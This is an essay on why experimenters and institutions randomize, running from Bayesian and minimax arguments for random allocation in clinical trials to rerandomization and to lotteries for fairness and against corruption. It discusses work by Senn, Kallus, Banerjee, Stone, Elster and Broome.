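An experimenter who picks the whole allocation in advance need not worry about a recruiter steering the trial, but she may steer it herself. In *A Bayesian Argument in Favor of Randomization*, the philosopher Zeno Swijtink (1982) used this possibility against the argument that a rational agent never needs to randomize. That argument relies on Savage's theory, and the paper begins with a remark Savage made in 1961. He wrote that a naive use of the theory makes randomization worthless to statistics, and added, "This conclusion does not sound right; and it is not right."

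Swijtink's dissertation, *Randomization in Experimental Design* (1982), starts from the fact that many allocations look equally informative "on paper" while the patients differ in ways that are not recorded. Those differences can influence whoever chooses among the allocations, and drawing one at random prevents this.

In the four-patient trial, the doctor who has no idea which patient has which score regards all six allocations as equally good, each with an expected squared error of 18.7. Suppose she picks one by hand, and something in the patients' manner leads her to treat C and D half the time and to choose each of the other five allocations a tenth of the time. Her expected squared error is then 0.5 × 36 + 0.1 × (36 + 16 + 16 + 4 + 4), or 25.6. If she suspects that she might choose this way, she has a reason to prefer the random draw, even by her own standards.

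The averaging argument is still mathematically valid, because it compares a draw with a definite allocation, such as "treat A and B", and "whichever I feel like" is not a definite allocation. She could also avoid the problem by choosing alphabetically, as long as names are unrelated to health. So the example shows that a draw can be better than choosing by hand, but not that it is better than every deterministic rule.

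Swijtink did not agree with Fisher either. He held that randomization alone can never validate a statistical analysis, because the allocation actually drawn is relevant information. He argued that how the experimenter arrived at it is equally relevant, a view that fits Rubin's account of how a Bayesian should treat the assignment.

### A doctor who invents the results

Senn's argument in "Fisher's game with the devil" is about the person who records the results. On each of eight occasions, a patient with asthma receives either a new drug or a placebo that looks and tastes the same, and a doctor measures how many litres of air the patient can breathe out in a second. Senn takes the worst case, as Fisher had done, and supposes that the drug is useless and the doctor is the Devil, who may write down any numbers he likes to make the drug look effective.

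Suppose the experimenter tosses a coin to choose between two orders, one of which has the drug on every day the other has the placebo, and tells the doctor both orders but not which was chosen. The doctor picks one and records 3.5 litres for each of its drug days and 2.5 for each of its placebo days. Half the time, the doctor will have picked the order actually used, and the drug will appear to work perfectly.

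If the experimenter instead draws the order at random from all 70 that have four drug days, the doctor can still write down four high numbers and four low ones, but the high numbers will fall on the drug days in only one trial in 70 on average. In those trials, the standard t-test would give a p-value of about two in a million, because it assumes a normal distribution, which the doctor's numbers do not follow. The randomization test gives 1/70, which is the true probability of being fooled in this way.

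Senn thinks that this should persuade Bayesians too. They need a likelihood for the recorded numbers, but those numbers depend partly on what the doctor guesses about the order. If the order is drawn at random and concealed, the probability that four invented high readings all fall on drug days is 1/70, however clever he is. If the experimenter chose the order by hand, a Bayesian would need to model how the doctor guesses the experimenter's choices.

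Lindley thought a haphazard order would be enough. Senn replies that if every order is possible, there is no good reason not to draw one at random, and if the experimenter avoids some orders, a good guesser can rule them out too. He calls the assumption that nobody will notice "the argument from the stupidity of others". He finds the same mistake in trials that begin by giving every patient a placebo, in the hope that patients don't know that doctors do this. He thinks patients should be able to read the entire trial plan and still not know what they are taking.

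A random draw does not protect every blinded trial. If the aim is to show that a new drug is as good as an established one, the doctor can write down 3.5 litres all eight times. The two drugs will look equally effective whatever the allocation, so he doesn't need to guess it.

### Whether blinding does the real work

Worrall accepts that randomization is an effective way to stop experimenters from choosing who gets the treatment. But in a passage that Martinez and Teira quote, he writes that "It is blinding (of the clinician) that does the real methodological work", and that randomization is just one way to blind the clinician.

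If "blinding" here means that the recruiter does not know the next assignment, Worrall is partly right. A well-hidden deterministic list prevents selection bias, whereas a random list does not if recruiters can read it. But a rule stays hidden only until somebody works it out. If the drug has an obvious side effect such as a rash, a recruiter who sees it in one patient can infer every later assignment under alternation, but only that patient's assignment under coin tosses. A statistician who had never met the patients could write an irregular list by hand, and the recruiters might never find a pattern in it, but readers of the trial would have to trust that they hadn't.

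A trial of surgery against physiotherapy can prevent steering by keeping the next assignment secret, even though it can't use blinding, in the sense of keeping clinicians from knowing what their patients are receiving. Everyone in the trial knows who had the operation, but if the order is unpredictable, even people who know all the earlier assignments can't work out the next one.

Blinding in this second sense guards against a bias that a draw cannot prevent. Wang and colleagues estimate that when patients know their treatment, the odds ratio for outcomes they report themselves is 0.36 times what it would otherwise be (interval 0.28 to 0.48), a far larger distortion than the 0.92 for poor concealment. The bias arises after the draw, when a patient who knows he had the real drug reports less pain.

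Martinez and Teira add that some choices cannot be made blind. An experimenter who deliberately balances the groups has to decide which traits to balance, and someone who hopes for a particular result can use that decision to steer the trial.

Even Gosset, who preferred systematic layouts for field trials, made an exception for experiments that depend on human judgement. In his last paper, which Cox quotes, he warned against giving the judges any hint of the order of the samples. He added that "it is better to let it be known that it is a random order". Judges who know this have no reason to look for a pattern.

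## Randomizing against the worst case and for a sceptical audience

In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin at the same moment, showing heads or tails. One player wins a penny if the coins match, and the other wins a penny if they differ. A player who follows a pattern, such as always showing heads, loses every round once the opponent works it out. A player who shows heads 60 per cent of the time loses an average of a fifth of a penny per round to an opponent who notices. But a player who tosses the coin and keeps the result hidden breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does.

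Tossing the coin is a mixed strategy and also the *minimax* strategy, meaning that it minimizes the largest possible expected loss. The averaging argument does not count against it, because that argument starts from a prior about what the opponent will do. A player who wins on a match and thinks the opponent is 55 per cent likely to show heads does best by showing heads every time. A minimax player gives up that small advantage for an expected result that does not depend on predicting the opponent correctly.

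### An adversary chooses the patients' health

Now suppose an adversary assigns the untreated scores 0, 2, 4 and 10 to the four patients, A to D. The adversary knows the doctor's method for choosing whom to treat, but not the result of any random draw. If the doctor always treats A and B, the adversary gives them 4 and 10, which makes the error 6 and the squared error 36. The adversary can do the same against any other fixed allocation. Tossing a coin to decide which of two fixed pairs to treat doesn't help, because swapping the pairs only changes the error from 6 to −6, and the squared error is still 36.

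If the doctor draws from all six allocations with equal chances, the expected squared error is 18.7 no matter how the adversary arranges the scores, because rearranging them only changes which allocation has which error. No other method can guarantee a lower expected error, because the adversary could arrange the scores at random, and then every allocation would have an expected squared error of 18.7.

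The doctor who did not know which patient had which score also expected 18.7 when she chose to treat A and B because their names come first in the alphabet. That figure was an average over her own beliefs, so it is only as reliable as those beliefs. The 18.7 for the draw is an average over the six possible allocations, and it is correct however the scores are arranged among the patients.

Kallus (2017), in *Optimal a priori balance in the design of controlled experiments*, proves a general version of this result. He considers designs that split the participants into two equal groups and are equally likely to treat either group. *Complete randomization* gives every equal split the same chance. If the experimenter knows nothing about how outcomes depend on the recorded traits, complete randomization has the smallest worst-case expected squared error of these designs for outcomes of a given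 overall spread. He calls this a "no free lunch" theorem because a design can improve on complete randomization for some outcomes only by doing worse for others.

Kallus (2020), in *On the Optimality of Randomization in Experimental Design*, considers an experimenter who fixes one way of dividing *n* patients in half and then tosses a coin for which half to treat. The worst-case squared error is *n* − 1 times what complete randomization would give, so the factor is 3 with four patients and 99 with 100. For example, if four patients' scores are 0, 0, 10 and 10, a fixed division can have a squared error of 100, while complete randomization has an expected squared error of 33.3. Enrolling more patients reduces the error from complete randomization but not the worst-case error of a fixed division.

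Kallus also constructs an example in which the division that best balances a recorded trait puts everyone with a high outcome in the same half. With 128 people, that division has an expected squared error of 4, compared with 0.03 for complete randomization. He agrees that readers will find the bizarre relationship between trait and outcome contrived, but argues that nobody can call it contrived without some idea of what a normal relationship would look like.

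### What the experimenter is willing to assume

Any such idea restricts the adversary, and Kallus shows that different restrictions lead to different familiar ways of balancing the groups.

| What the experimenter assumes about expected outcomes | Method that follows |
|---|---|
| They are the same for people with identical recorded traits, and could differ by any amount otherwise | Divide identical people equally between the groups and randomize the rest |
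| They are similar for people with similar traits | Put similar people in pairs and toss a coin within each pair |
| They rise or fall in a straight line with each trait | Make the groups' average traits as close as possible |

Reasonable assumptions can greatly reduce error in ordinary data. Kallus simulated trials of an imaginary treatment using the records of 442 diabetes patients, which included ten measurements for each patient and the progress of the disease a year later. Redrawing the groups until they had similar averages on all ten measurements cut the expected squared error to about 60 per cent of what complete randomization gave. Redrawing based on only the four most important measurements cut it to 53 per cent. His own method, in which a computer finds the best-balanced division under an assumed form of relationship between the measurements and the outcome, cut it to about 35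 per cent.

Designing a trial around a false assumption can increase its error. In the four-patient trial, if we assume that A and B are the two in poor health, we can toss one coin between A and B and another between C and D. The expected squared error is 10 if the assumption is true, but it can reach 26 if an adversary arranges the scores. A draw from all six allocations guarantees 18.7.

Even under a true assumption, the minimax design usually draws from several divisions, which places it between complete randomization and a single division with a coin toss. Kallus finds that a single division with a coin toss is the best design only in special cases, such as when the experimenter already knows the whole pattern of the outcomes except its scale.

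### An experimenter with an audience

Unlike the imaginary adversary who sets patients' health, a reviewer who disagrees with the experimenter may be real. Suppose that three reviewers will judge the four-patient trial. All three expect A to score 0 without treatment, but they disagree about B, C and D. The first expects them to score 2, 4 and 10, the second 4, 10 and 2, and the third 10, 2 and 4. The table shows the squared error that each reviewer expects.

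| Treated | Reviewer who thinks D is healthiest | Reviewer who thinks C is healthiest | Reviewer who thinks B is healthiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D, or B and C | 4 | 36 | 16 |
| A and C, or B and D | 16 | 4 | 36 |
| A and B, or C and D | 36 | 16 | 4 |
| Equal chances for all six | 18.7 | 18.7 | 18.7 |

Every fixed allocation looks terrible to one of the reviewers. No reviewer prefers the random draw, but none of them expects an error as large as 36 from it.

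Banerjee and colleagues build their theory of experiments on this kind of disagreement. In their model, a decision-maker runs an experiment and then gives a treatment either to everyone in a population or to nobody. Each person's outcome is a success or a failure, and the aim is a high success rate. The decision-maker values an experiment as follows:

Value = λ × (expected success rate under her own prior) + (1 − λ) × (expected success rate under the least favourable prior in the audience)

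The weight λ is between 0 and 1. A decision-maker with λ = 1 ignores the audience and is the rational agent described in the averaging argument. Economists call the attitude behind a lower λ *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of relying on probabilities that may be wrong. Banerjee and colleagues note that the audience can also stand for the decision-maker's own doubts.

Suppose the doctor agrees with the reviewer who thinks D is healthiest, and let λ be the weight she puts on her own opinion. If we measure her loss by squared error instead of success rates, treating A and D gives a loss of 4λ + 36(1 − λ), while the draw gives 18.7 for any λ. At λ = 0.8, treating A and D gives 10.4, so she should not randomize. At λ = 0.3 it gives 26.4, so the draw is better. The two are equal when λ is about 0.54.

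This case for randomizing depends on disagreement within the audience. If all its members shared one prior, the doctor could combine it with her own into a single weighted prior, and the averaging argument would apply again.

### Critics whom a fixed allocation cannot convince

The main theorems need an assumption that Banerjee and colleagues call *limited extrapolation*. Suppose a trial has 20 participants, each representing a different type of person, and treats ten of them. It provides no evidence about how the other ten would respond to the treatment. A critic might think that everyone has a 50 per cent chance of success with or without treatment, except that the treatment would either succeed for all ten untreated types or fail for all of them, with equal probability.

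In this critic's view, treating everyone gives a success rate of either 75 or 25 per cent, with equal probability, and treating nobody gives 50 per cent. Someone who knew the truth would get 75 per cent half the time and 50 per cent otherwise, an average of 62.5 per cent. The critic has learned nothing from the trial about the types she is unsure of, so she expects only 50 per cent whichever policy the decision-maker chooses. The shortfall is 12.5 percentage points, or 1/8.

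Limited extrapolation requires the audience to contain such a critic for every possible fixed allocation, with a shortfall of at least ξ, here 1/8. The shortfall must remain even if the trial reveals the exact success rate of every combination of person and treatment it covers. A random draw is very likely to give any one of these critics her answer. She needs to see only one treated person of the types she is unsure of, and a random draw of ten people out of 20 misses all of those types with a probability of only 1 in 184,756.

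Banerjee and colleagues prove results for small and large samples. If λ is 1, some deterministic experiment is at least as good as any other experiment. For almost every prior under which each participant adds useful information, one deterministic experiment is strictly the best. This remains true if the decision-maker gives the audience a little weight.

For large samples the result reverses. The best experiment falls short of what the decision-maker could achieve by knowing the truth by at most √(1/N), where N is the number of participants. Every deterministic experiment falls short by more than (1 − λ)ξ, however large it is. So randomization is certain to be better once

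√(1/N) < (1 − λ)ξ

With ξ = 1/8 and equal weight on the experimenter and the audience, this happens when there are more than 256 participants. If the experimenter puts a weight of 0.9 on her own prior, it takes more than 6,400 participants. Randomizing may be better in smaller trials too, but the theorem does not guarantee it. An ordinary trial with two equal, randomly chosen groups is within √(1/N) for every prior, so the decision-maker can use one without working out λ or knowing what the critics believe.

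The theorem assumes that there are always types of people whom the trial has not observed under one of the treatments. If there were only ten types, a large deterministic trial could try both treatments on every type, and no critic of this kind would remain. The assumption also excludes a critic who is certain that nothing works, because no experiment would be useful to her. Banerjee and colleagues do not need this assumption if the decision-maker minimizes regret, which means judging a policy by how much worse it is than the better one.

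They argue that the theory fits what experimenters do. Early drug trials that check for toxic effects are small and do not randomize. A firm trying out new machinery may give it to its best teams, so that operators' mistakes do not confuse the results. Companies seeking approval for a drug have to convince regulators, doctors and investors, and they randomize. Firms that test online advertisements have nobody else to convince, but they can get enormous samples, and they randomize too. These are broad patterns, and other theories also predict some of them. For example, regulators would demand randomization in drug trials just to stop companies from steering the results.

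Banerjee and colleagues distinguish their explanation from that one because they think a team whose members all want the truth, but start with different beliefs, would still find randomization useful. They also warn against rules that only seem random. In a well-known study of treatment for worms, the researchers grouped schools by administrative area and then assigned them in alphabetical order. Deaton criticized this method, although a later paper argued that the precautions had been sufficient. The researchers could have avoided the dispute by assigning the schools at random.

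### Experiments to learn and experiments to prove

Savage suggested in 1962 that people may need randomization partly because "more than one person is ordinarily concerned with an investigation". Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999), in *Randomization in a Bayesian Perspective*, quote this remark at the start of their attempt to explain randomization to Bayesians. Ghosh (2005), in *Role of Randomization in Bayesian Analysis*, explains that they distinguish experiments to learn from experiments to prove. Someone who designs an experiment and is the only person who will act on the results would not randomize. A drug trial is an experiment to prove, since the company behind it has to convince statisticians, doctors and a regulator.

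Suppes had made a similar argument in 1983. He conceded that a deterministic design is often best under the experimenter's own prior, but argued that a scientist also has to persuade critical colleagues. If the design is deterministic, one of them will probably say that the experimenter biased it, perhaps unconsciously, towards the result he wanted. Departing from an announced random draw has to be deliberate, and Suppes calls it "a form of scientific perjury". He compares letting an unconscious bias into a deterministic design to a venial sin, and violating an announced random design to a mortal one.

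Suppes adds that a scientist can describe a standard random design in a few words, while a design that is optimal under some prior needs a long and possibly tedious explanation of that prior. He thinks the standard design usually loses too little precision to worry about.

His distinction between the two sins is less clear in practice. Banerjee and colleagues cite a survey which found that many development economists draw again if they dislike the first allocation, and do not report it. Few of them would consider this perjury. An announced draw is therefore more convincing if an outsider can check that it happened only once, or that the researchers followed a stated rule for repeating it.

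Kadane and colleagues think that readers should be able to trust an experiment without judging the experimenter's motives, and that any design that runs on "automatic pilot" once it has started allows this, not only randomization. Ghosh describes one such design that doctors used at Johns Hopkins. A few experts agree on which diagnostic measurements matter, and the researchers record each expert's opinion of how patients with given measurements will do on each treatment. These opinions determine which treatment each expert would prefer for a new patient, and the researchers pick one of the preferred treatments at random.

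No patient in such a trial receives a treatment that all the experts consider inferior for patients like them, which is an ethical advantage. But if all the experts prefer the same treatment for a certain kind of patient, nobody of that kind gets the other treatment. The researchers then have to estimate its effect on those patients from a model, which a sceptic can dispute.

*Optimal Bayesian Randomization* (Berry and Kadane, 1997) describes a model in which randomization is strictly better than any deterministic choice, even for Bayesians. The model's most important feature is that several parties make different decisions and see different data. *In Defense of Randomization* (Bonassi, Nishimura and Stern) develops the idea with two simple examples.

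In one of them, two Brazilian funding agencies can afford an experiment only if they share the cost, and the budget covers only one of two possible measurements. Each agency thinks that a different measurement is informative and that the other is worthless. An agency values the results of the measurement it trusts at 0.36 and its share of the cost at 0.1, so it gains 0.26 if the experiment uses that measurement and loses 0.1 if it uses the other. Neither agency will pay for the other's choice. If they toss a coin to choose the measurement, each expects to gain 0.5 × 0.26 − 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.08, so they both agree. They would also both agree to a lottery that gave either measurement any probability between 0.27 and 0.73.

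In the other example, one person chooses a patient to examine and another acts on the result. There are two patients, and each is equally likely to be convenient or inconvenient to reach. The examination is right 70 per cent of the time for a convenient patient and 80 per cent for an inconvenient one. A researcher who is free to choose will take a convenient patient if there is one, so the result is right 72.5 per cent of the time. Choosing at random raises this to 75 per cent. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −2, the expected value rises from 0.175 to 0.25.

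Bonassi and colleagues admit that the person acting on the result would do equally well by choosing a patient himself. Swijtink's argument has the same gap, since choosing alphabetically could do as well as the draw. Bonassi and colleagues reply that a government agency has to publish one rule for all researchers, and it is hard to think of a deterministic rule that no researcher could exploit.

### The objection that nature is not an opponent

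Basu's complaint about playing poker against Mother Nature applies to the adversary too, since nobody arranges patients' health to spoil a trial. Kallus defends the approach by arguing that an experimenter without information about the outcomes has no basis for choosing a probability distribution for them, so he looks for a guarantee that doesn't require one. The adversary is a way to calculate that guarantee, which someone can want without believing that the worst case is likely.

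The guarantee also depends on the worst case being fixed before the draw, as Banerjee and colleagues assume. Kasy lets the worst case depend on the result of the draw, which is like letting the opponent in matching pennies look at the coin. Fixing it beforehand seems more natural for the patients' health, because a draw cannot change how healthy somebody already was. It is less natural for an audience, because critics who read a published trial know which patients had the treatment. Banerjee and colleagues concede that, looking at the details, "someone may well find issue with it". A draw can get people with different beliefs to agree on a procedure beforehand, but they may still disagree about what it produced.

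A more serious objection is that a minimax experimenter ignores good information. Suppose the doctor is 99 per cent sure that the untreated scores of A to D are 0, 2, 4 and 10 in that order, and gives the other 1 per cent to the arrangement that is worst for treating A and D. Treating A and D then has an expected squared error of 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 36, or 4.3. A strict minimax doctor would still draw at random, with an expected squared error of 18.7. Banerjee and colleagues avoid this extreme by giving weight to the experimenter's own prior, but their theory has no rule for how much weight is right or how odd a critic has to be before the experimenter can ignore her.

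Kapelner, Krieger and colleagues (2018), in *Harmonizing Fully Optimal Designs with Classic Randomization in Fixed Trial Experiments*, call the worst case "cynically adversarial". In their example, six people form three pairs. The people in each pair are identical in a recorded trait but have exactly opposite values of a hidden one. Splitting every pair balances the recorded trait perfectly, but it always puts the opposite hidden values in different groups, where they cannot cancel out. The expected squared error is 0.75, compared with 0.58 for a draw that ignores the pairs. But if the hidden traits are random, such a pattern is very improbable, and its probability falls exponentially as the trial grows.

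Kapelner and colleagues show that the best design depends on how the experimenter treats those hidden traits. Complete randomization minimizes the error for the worst possible pattern, while perfect balance on the recorded traits, which Kasy recommends, minimizes the average error over all patterns. But perfect balance gains very little over simpler methods such as matching in pairs, since most of the remaining error comes from the hidden traits. It also makes very large errors more likely, so Kapelner and colleagues prefer to minimize the error at a bad but not impossible level, such as the worst 5 per cent of patterns. The best design by that standard is more random than perfect balance but less random than complete randomization.

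Kapelner, Krieger and Azriel later improved this standard in *The Pairwise Matching Design is Optimal under Extreme Noise and Extreme Assignments* (2024). Because a real trial has only one allocation, they count bad luck with the draw together with bad luck with the patients. They prove that, among designs that randomize within blocks, the best one in large trials is to match people in pairs and toss a coin for each pair. So even researchers who think the worst case is too pessimistic would still randomize a great deal.

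### Drawing several times and keeping the best

Rerandomization is another compromise. The experimenter draws several allocations and keeps the one with the most similar groups, or redraws until the groups are similar enough. Suppose the doctor in the four-patient trial believes that patients A to D have scores of 0, 2, 4 and 10, respectively, and keeps whichever allocation looks best to her. The table shows the expected squared error both if she is right and if an adversary has arranged the scores.

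| Number of draws | If the doctor is right | In the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.7 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 25.8 |
| 5 | 5.7 | 33.3 |
| No limit | 4 | 36 |

Extra draws make the result better if her beliefs are correct and worse if they are not. After five draws she has almost certainly found her favourite division, so the procedure is nearly deterministic.

A large trial has so many possible allocations that choosing the best of a moderate number of random draws is still far from deterministic. Banerjee and colleagues prove that if the experimenter keeps the best of K allocations in a trial with N participants, the shortfall is at most 2√((ln K)/N) under any prior. With 10,000 participants, the limit is about 4 percentage points for the best of 100 draws and 6 for the best of 10,000. For a single draw, it is 1 point. These are upper limits, and the actual shortfall may be much smaller.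 It shrinks towards zero as the trial grows, unless the number of draws also grows extremely fast. With 2<sup>N</sup> draws, which is about a million for only 20 participants, some shortfall remains however large the trial is.

This result also applies to Kasy's search for the best of 500 random allocations. The limit for 500 draws is only 16 per cent higher than for 100, so in a large trial an experimenter who follows his advice would keep most of the protection that Kasy considers unnecessary.

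Banerjee and colleagues recommend 100 draws, or one per participant if there are fewer than 100 participants. The best of 100 draws has a 99 per cent chance of being among the most balanced 5 per cent of all allocations. Another option is to draw one allocation at random from that 5 per cent. They warn against fixed targets, such as a difference in average age of less than a week, because the experimenter may not realize that only a handful of allocations can meet them.

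Recent research examines the same trade-off. *Does Rerandomization Help Beyond Covariate Adjustment?* (2025), a review, describes rerandomization as a way to discard clearly unbalanced allocations while still allowing tests based on the draw. It also cites work on balance standards that become stricter as the sample grows, moving the design from complete randomization towards the best-balanced allocation. *Rerandomization under Interference* (2026) considers trials in which treating one person can affect another, as in vaccination. It warns that too strict a standard makes a design less robust to unrecorded traits, which partly cancels the benefit. Strict standards also take many draws to meet, and *Fast Rerandomization for Balancing Covariates in Randomized Experiments* (2026) proposes a faster way to compute suitable allocations.

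The theorem about K draws holds whatever the reason for preferring one allocation to another. Banerjee and colleagues therefore suggest that experimenters could ask funders or local communities to state their preferences in advance, then randomly draw as many as 100 allocations and use the one that best fits those preferences. A charity that wants the neediest villages treated could then have some influence on the selection without choosing the villages itself.

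## Drawing lots to keep out bad reasons and to honour equal claims

A charity that wants the neediest villages treated has a good reason for its preference. But when a government decides who gets a cheap flat or who has to fight in a war, some of the people who influence the decision have bad reasons, such as prejudice, friendship or a bribe. One argument for drawing lots is that it keeps these reasons out. Another is that people with equally strong claims to something should have equal chances of getting it. The two arguments often support the same lottery, but they depend on different premises, and a draw can satisfy one and fail the other.

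### Keeping out bad reasons

The political theorist Peter Stone built his book *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) around the argument that drawing lots keeps out bad reasons. Stone writes that a draw has a "sanitizing effect". Nobody can predict its result from the information available, so nobody's reasons for preferring one option, good or bad, can influence it. According to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stone's *lottery principle* is that a lottery is the right method when the bad reasons it keeps out outweigh the good ones.

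In the comments on a blog post, *Sanitization, Arrationality or should it be called Super-Humanity?*, Stone separated reasons for choosing a method from reasons for choosing an option. This distinction explains how someone can have a good reason to ignore reasons, which may seem contradictory. A council can have a good reason to draw lots for a flat but no reason to prefer the applicant who wins. Stone added that a draw excludes even reasons people do not acknowledge, so it protects against unconscious prejudice as well as bribery.

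An invented example shows how bad the reasons have to be. An official must give a flat to one of two applicants, one of whom needs it more. When deciding honestly, the official picks the needier applicant 90 per cent of the time. When deciding for a bad reason, the official picks whoever has better connections, and that person is the needier one only 20 per cent of the time. If bad reasons settle a fraction *q* of the decisions, then:

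Probability of picking the needier applicant = 0.9(1 − q) + 0.2q = 0.9 − 0.7q

A coin toss picks the needier applicant half the time. It does better than the official only if *q* is above 4/7, which means the official is corrupt in most cases. If well-connected applicants were as likely as others to be needier, the coin would never do better.

This calculation covers only who gets the flat, but choosing for bad reasons does other damage. People who know that connections matter will spend time and money on them. Elster points out that a draw stops officials from rewarding friends and punishing enemies, and removes applicants' reason to bribe or threaten officials. Courts that assign judges by lot rely on similar effects.

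A draw can be useful even when it replaces a good criterion. Physical fitness may be the best basis for choosing soldiers, but men have mutilated themselves to avoid service. American professional basketball used to give the last-placed team first choice of new players, which gave weak teams a reason to lose. Elster reports that the league replaced this rule with a lottery among the bottom eight teams.

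Draws also remove useful incentives. People have no reason to study for a post that goes to a random applicant. Elster objects to awarding research grants by lottery, even though peer review is expensive and unreliable, because different people would apply if they knew that chance decided. He also knows of no society where a whole farm goes to one heir chosen by lot. That would treat the heirs equally and keep the farm in one piece, but none of them would have time to prepare for running it.

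Institutions can avoid some of these drawbacks by using good reasons to form the pool and then drawing lots within it. Israel gave applicants for public housing points for things like dependants and current housing. Those with many points entered lotteries for the best homes, and those with fewer entered lotteries for less attractive ones.

The radio programme Philosophy Talk contrasts the military draft, where a lottery seemed a good way to stop well-connected people from manipulating the selection, with tax rates, where a lottery would be absurd. Stone's principle explains the difference. Ability to pay is a good reason for taxing one person more than another, and a published formula can apply it with little room for favouritism by officials.

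Oliver Dowlen gives a similar account of choosing political officials by lot. He calls the lot *arational*, meaning that it involves no reasoning, good or bad, and thinks its main purpose was to protect politics from factions and corruption. According to *The Luck of the Draw*, a review of Stone's book on the blog Equality by Lot, Dowlen denies that the lot has anything to do with making an assembly representative. Stone accepts representation as a goal but tries to explain it, too, by the exclusion of reasons. The reviewer finds this unconvincing, and that seems right. A loaded die excludes reasons as well as a fair one does, as long as nobody knows about the loading. A large random sample is likely to resemble the population because everyone has a known chance of being in it.

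Stone concedes that the protection "does not last once the officials are identified and reachable". Florence, which drew many of its officials by lot, therefore gave them very short terms. The short terms left them little time to enrich themselves but also gave them no reason to plan ahead.

### When finding a reason costs too much

Even an honest decision-maker can do harm by searching too long for a decisive reason. Elster's main example is a custody dispute in which a court cannot easily tell which parent would be better for the child. An inquiry may take months and hurt the child, while a coin toss takes seconds. Suppose that an inquiry would raise the chance of finding the better parent from 50 to 60 per cent, and that living with the better parent is worth 10 points more to the child than living with the other. The inquiry is then worth 0.1 × 10, or 1 point. If prolonging the dispute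 harms the child by more than that, the court should not hold an inquiry.

One critic called tossing a coin for custody callous and an evasion of responsibility. Elster thinks people resist it because of an "addiction to reason". He describes an unpublished experiment by Amos Tversky, in which people could take one of two flats or go on looking and risk losing both. Some saw two good flats, one cheaper and the other closer to campus. Others saw two rather poor flats, one of which was better in both respects. More people in the first group went on looking, even though their flats were better, apparently because they wanted a clear reason for their choice.

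The burden of deciding is a reason to use any quick method, including following the judge's first impression. To justify drawing lots in particular, Elster needs another reason, such as the danger that the first impression is prejudiced.

### One good and two equal claims

The argument from fairness applies even if nobody is corrupt and deciding takes no time or money. The economist Peter Diamond (1967) gave the standard example while criticizing John Harsanyi's utilitarian theory, which ranks policies by the sum of people's expected benefits. In his example, two people, A and B, have equal claims to one indivisible good, which is worth 1 to whoever gets it.

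| Policy | A's expected benefit | B's expected benefit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The policies are equally good by Harsanyi's standard, but Diamond preferred the coin toss because it gives B a fair chance. Giving the good to A and giving it to B are each worth 1, so by the averaging argument the coin toss cannot be worth more than 1. Diamond therefore has to reject the premise that only outcomes matter. Harsanyi replied, as Segal reports in *Randomization and Fairness*, that a lottery does not create equality, because one person still ends up with everything and the other with nothing.

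The philosopher John Broome has tried to explain what the coin toss gives to B. A *claim*, in his sense, is a reason to give someone a good, where giving it is a duty owed to that person. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so two patients with equal claims to one kidney should get equal amounts of it. A surgeon could achieve this by throwing the kidney away. Broome accepts this, and *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that fairness can be perfect when the candidates get very little of the good, "or indeed none at all". But wasting the kidney helps nobody, so the surgeon has a strong reason to accept some unfairness. Giving the patients equal chances reduces that unfairness, because each receives what Broome calls "a sort of surrogate satisfaction" of the claim.

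Fairness in this sense can conflict with doing the most good. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, considers a rescuer who can save either five people or one, all with equal claims. For Broome, tossing a coin is fairest, since it gives all six people the same chance, but it saves only three on average. Someone can accept that and still save the five because they think saving two more people on average matters more than fairness.

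### Whether a chance is worth anything to the loser

Wasserman (1996), in *Let them Eat Chances*, doubts that a lottery makes an allocation any fairer, though he thinks it can express that the claimants have equal status. Stone develops this criticism. If a chance at a kidney made up for not getting it, the loser ought to have a bigger chance than the winner. But nobody can give one patient the kidney and the other a greater chance of getting it. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this persuasive. Broome could answer that he wants to satisfy both claims equally before the draw, not compensate the loser afterwards, but he would still have to explain why a chance satisfies a claim at all.

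Henning, in *From Choice to Chance?*, argues that it doesn't. Several hungry people want the only can of food. If the organizers are going to hand out can openers first and the can later, everyone has a reason to want an opener. But an opener is no consolation to those who don't get the can, and they would have lost nothing if the organizers had given only the winner an opener, along with the can.

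In another of Henning's examples, you and a stranger need rescuing, and the rescuer will either toss a coin or save the person whose name is on a piece of paper. You think the name is equally likely to be yours or the stranger's. The coin gives you no better prospect of survival than the paper, so Henning sees no reason to give anything up for it. If you thought the name was even slightly more likely to be yours, it would be strange to prefer the coin because it also gave you a "chance". For Henning, the probability is only a way to calculate the value of a prospect, and counting the chance as a further good would be double counting.

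This is a strong objection to treating a chance as a benefit, but it does not fully answer Diamond's example. Tossing a coin instead of letting B lose for certain makes B better off and A worse off, so the case for the coin has to rest on how the person in charge treats them, not on a benefit to both. Stone (2009), in *Lotteries, Justice and Probability*, accordingly separates the fairness of an outcome from the fairness of treatment, and holds that fairness of treatment shows only in the intentions of whoever makes the allocation.

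Lazenby thinks Wasserman's view gives too little weight to chances people have already had. Suppose A entered a draw for a kidney last week and lost, while B has never been in one. This week the hospital can enter only one of them in a new draw. Many people would choose B, because A has already had a chance. Someone who thinks a lottery only expresses equal status cannot easily explain this, since A's losing ticket was worth nothing. But Lazenby also disagrees with Broome, who would sometimes accept a less fair outcome in exchange for a fairer distribution of chances. Lazenby would use chances only to decide between outcomes that are equally fair.

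### Slightly unequal claims

Claims are seldom exactly equal. Suppose that years of life gained are the right measure of a claim, and that one patient would gain ten years from a kidney and another nine. Stone holds that an institution should satisfy stronger claims first, so the first patient gets the kidney. If both would gain ten years, a lottery would give each an even chance. A difference of one year therefore cuts the second patient's chance from 50 per cent to zero.

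Broome's weighted lottery avoids this jump. It gives the patients chances of 10/19 and 9/19, or about 53 and 47 per cent, and loses about half a year of life on average compared with choosing the stronger claim. If the gains are 20 years and 5 years instead, the weaker claimant still has a one in five chance, and the average loss rises to 3 years (0.2 × 15).

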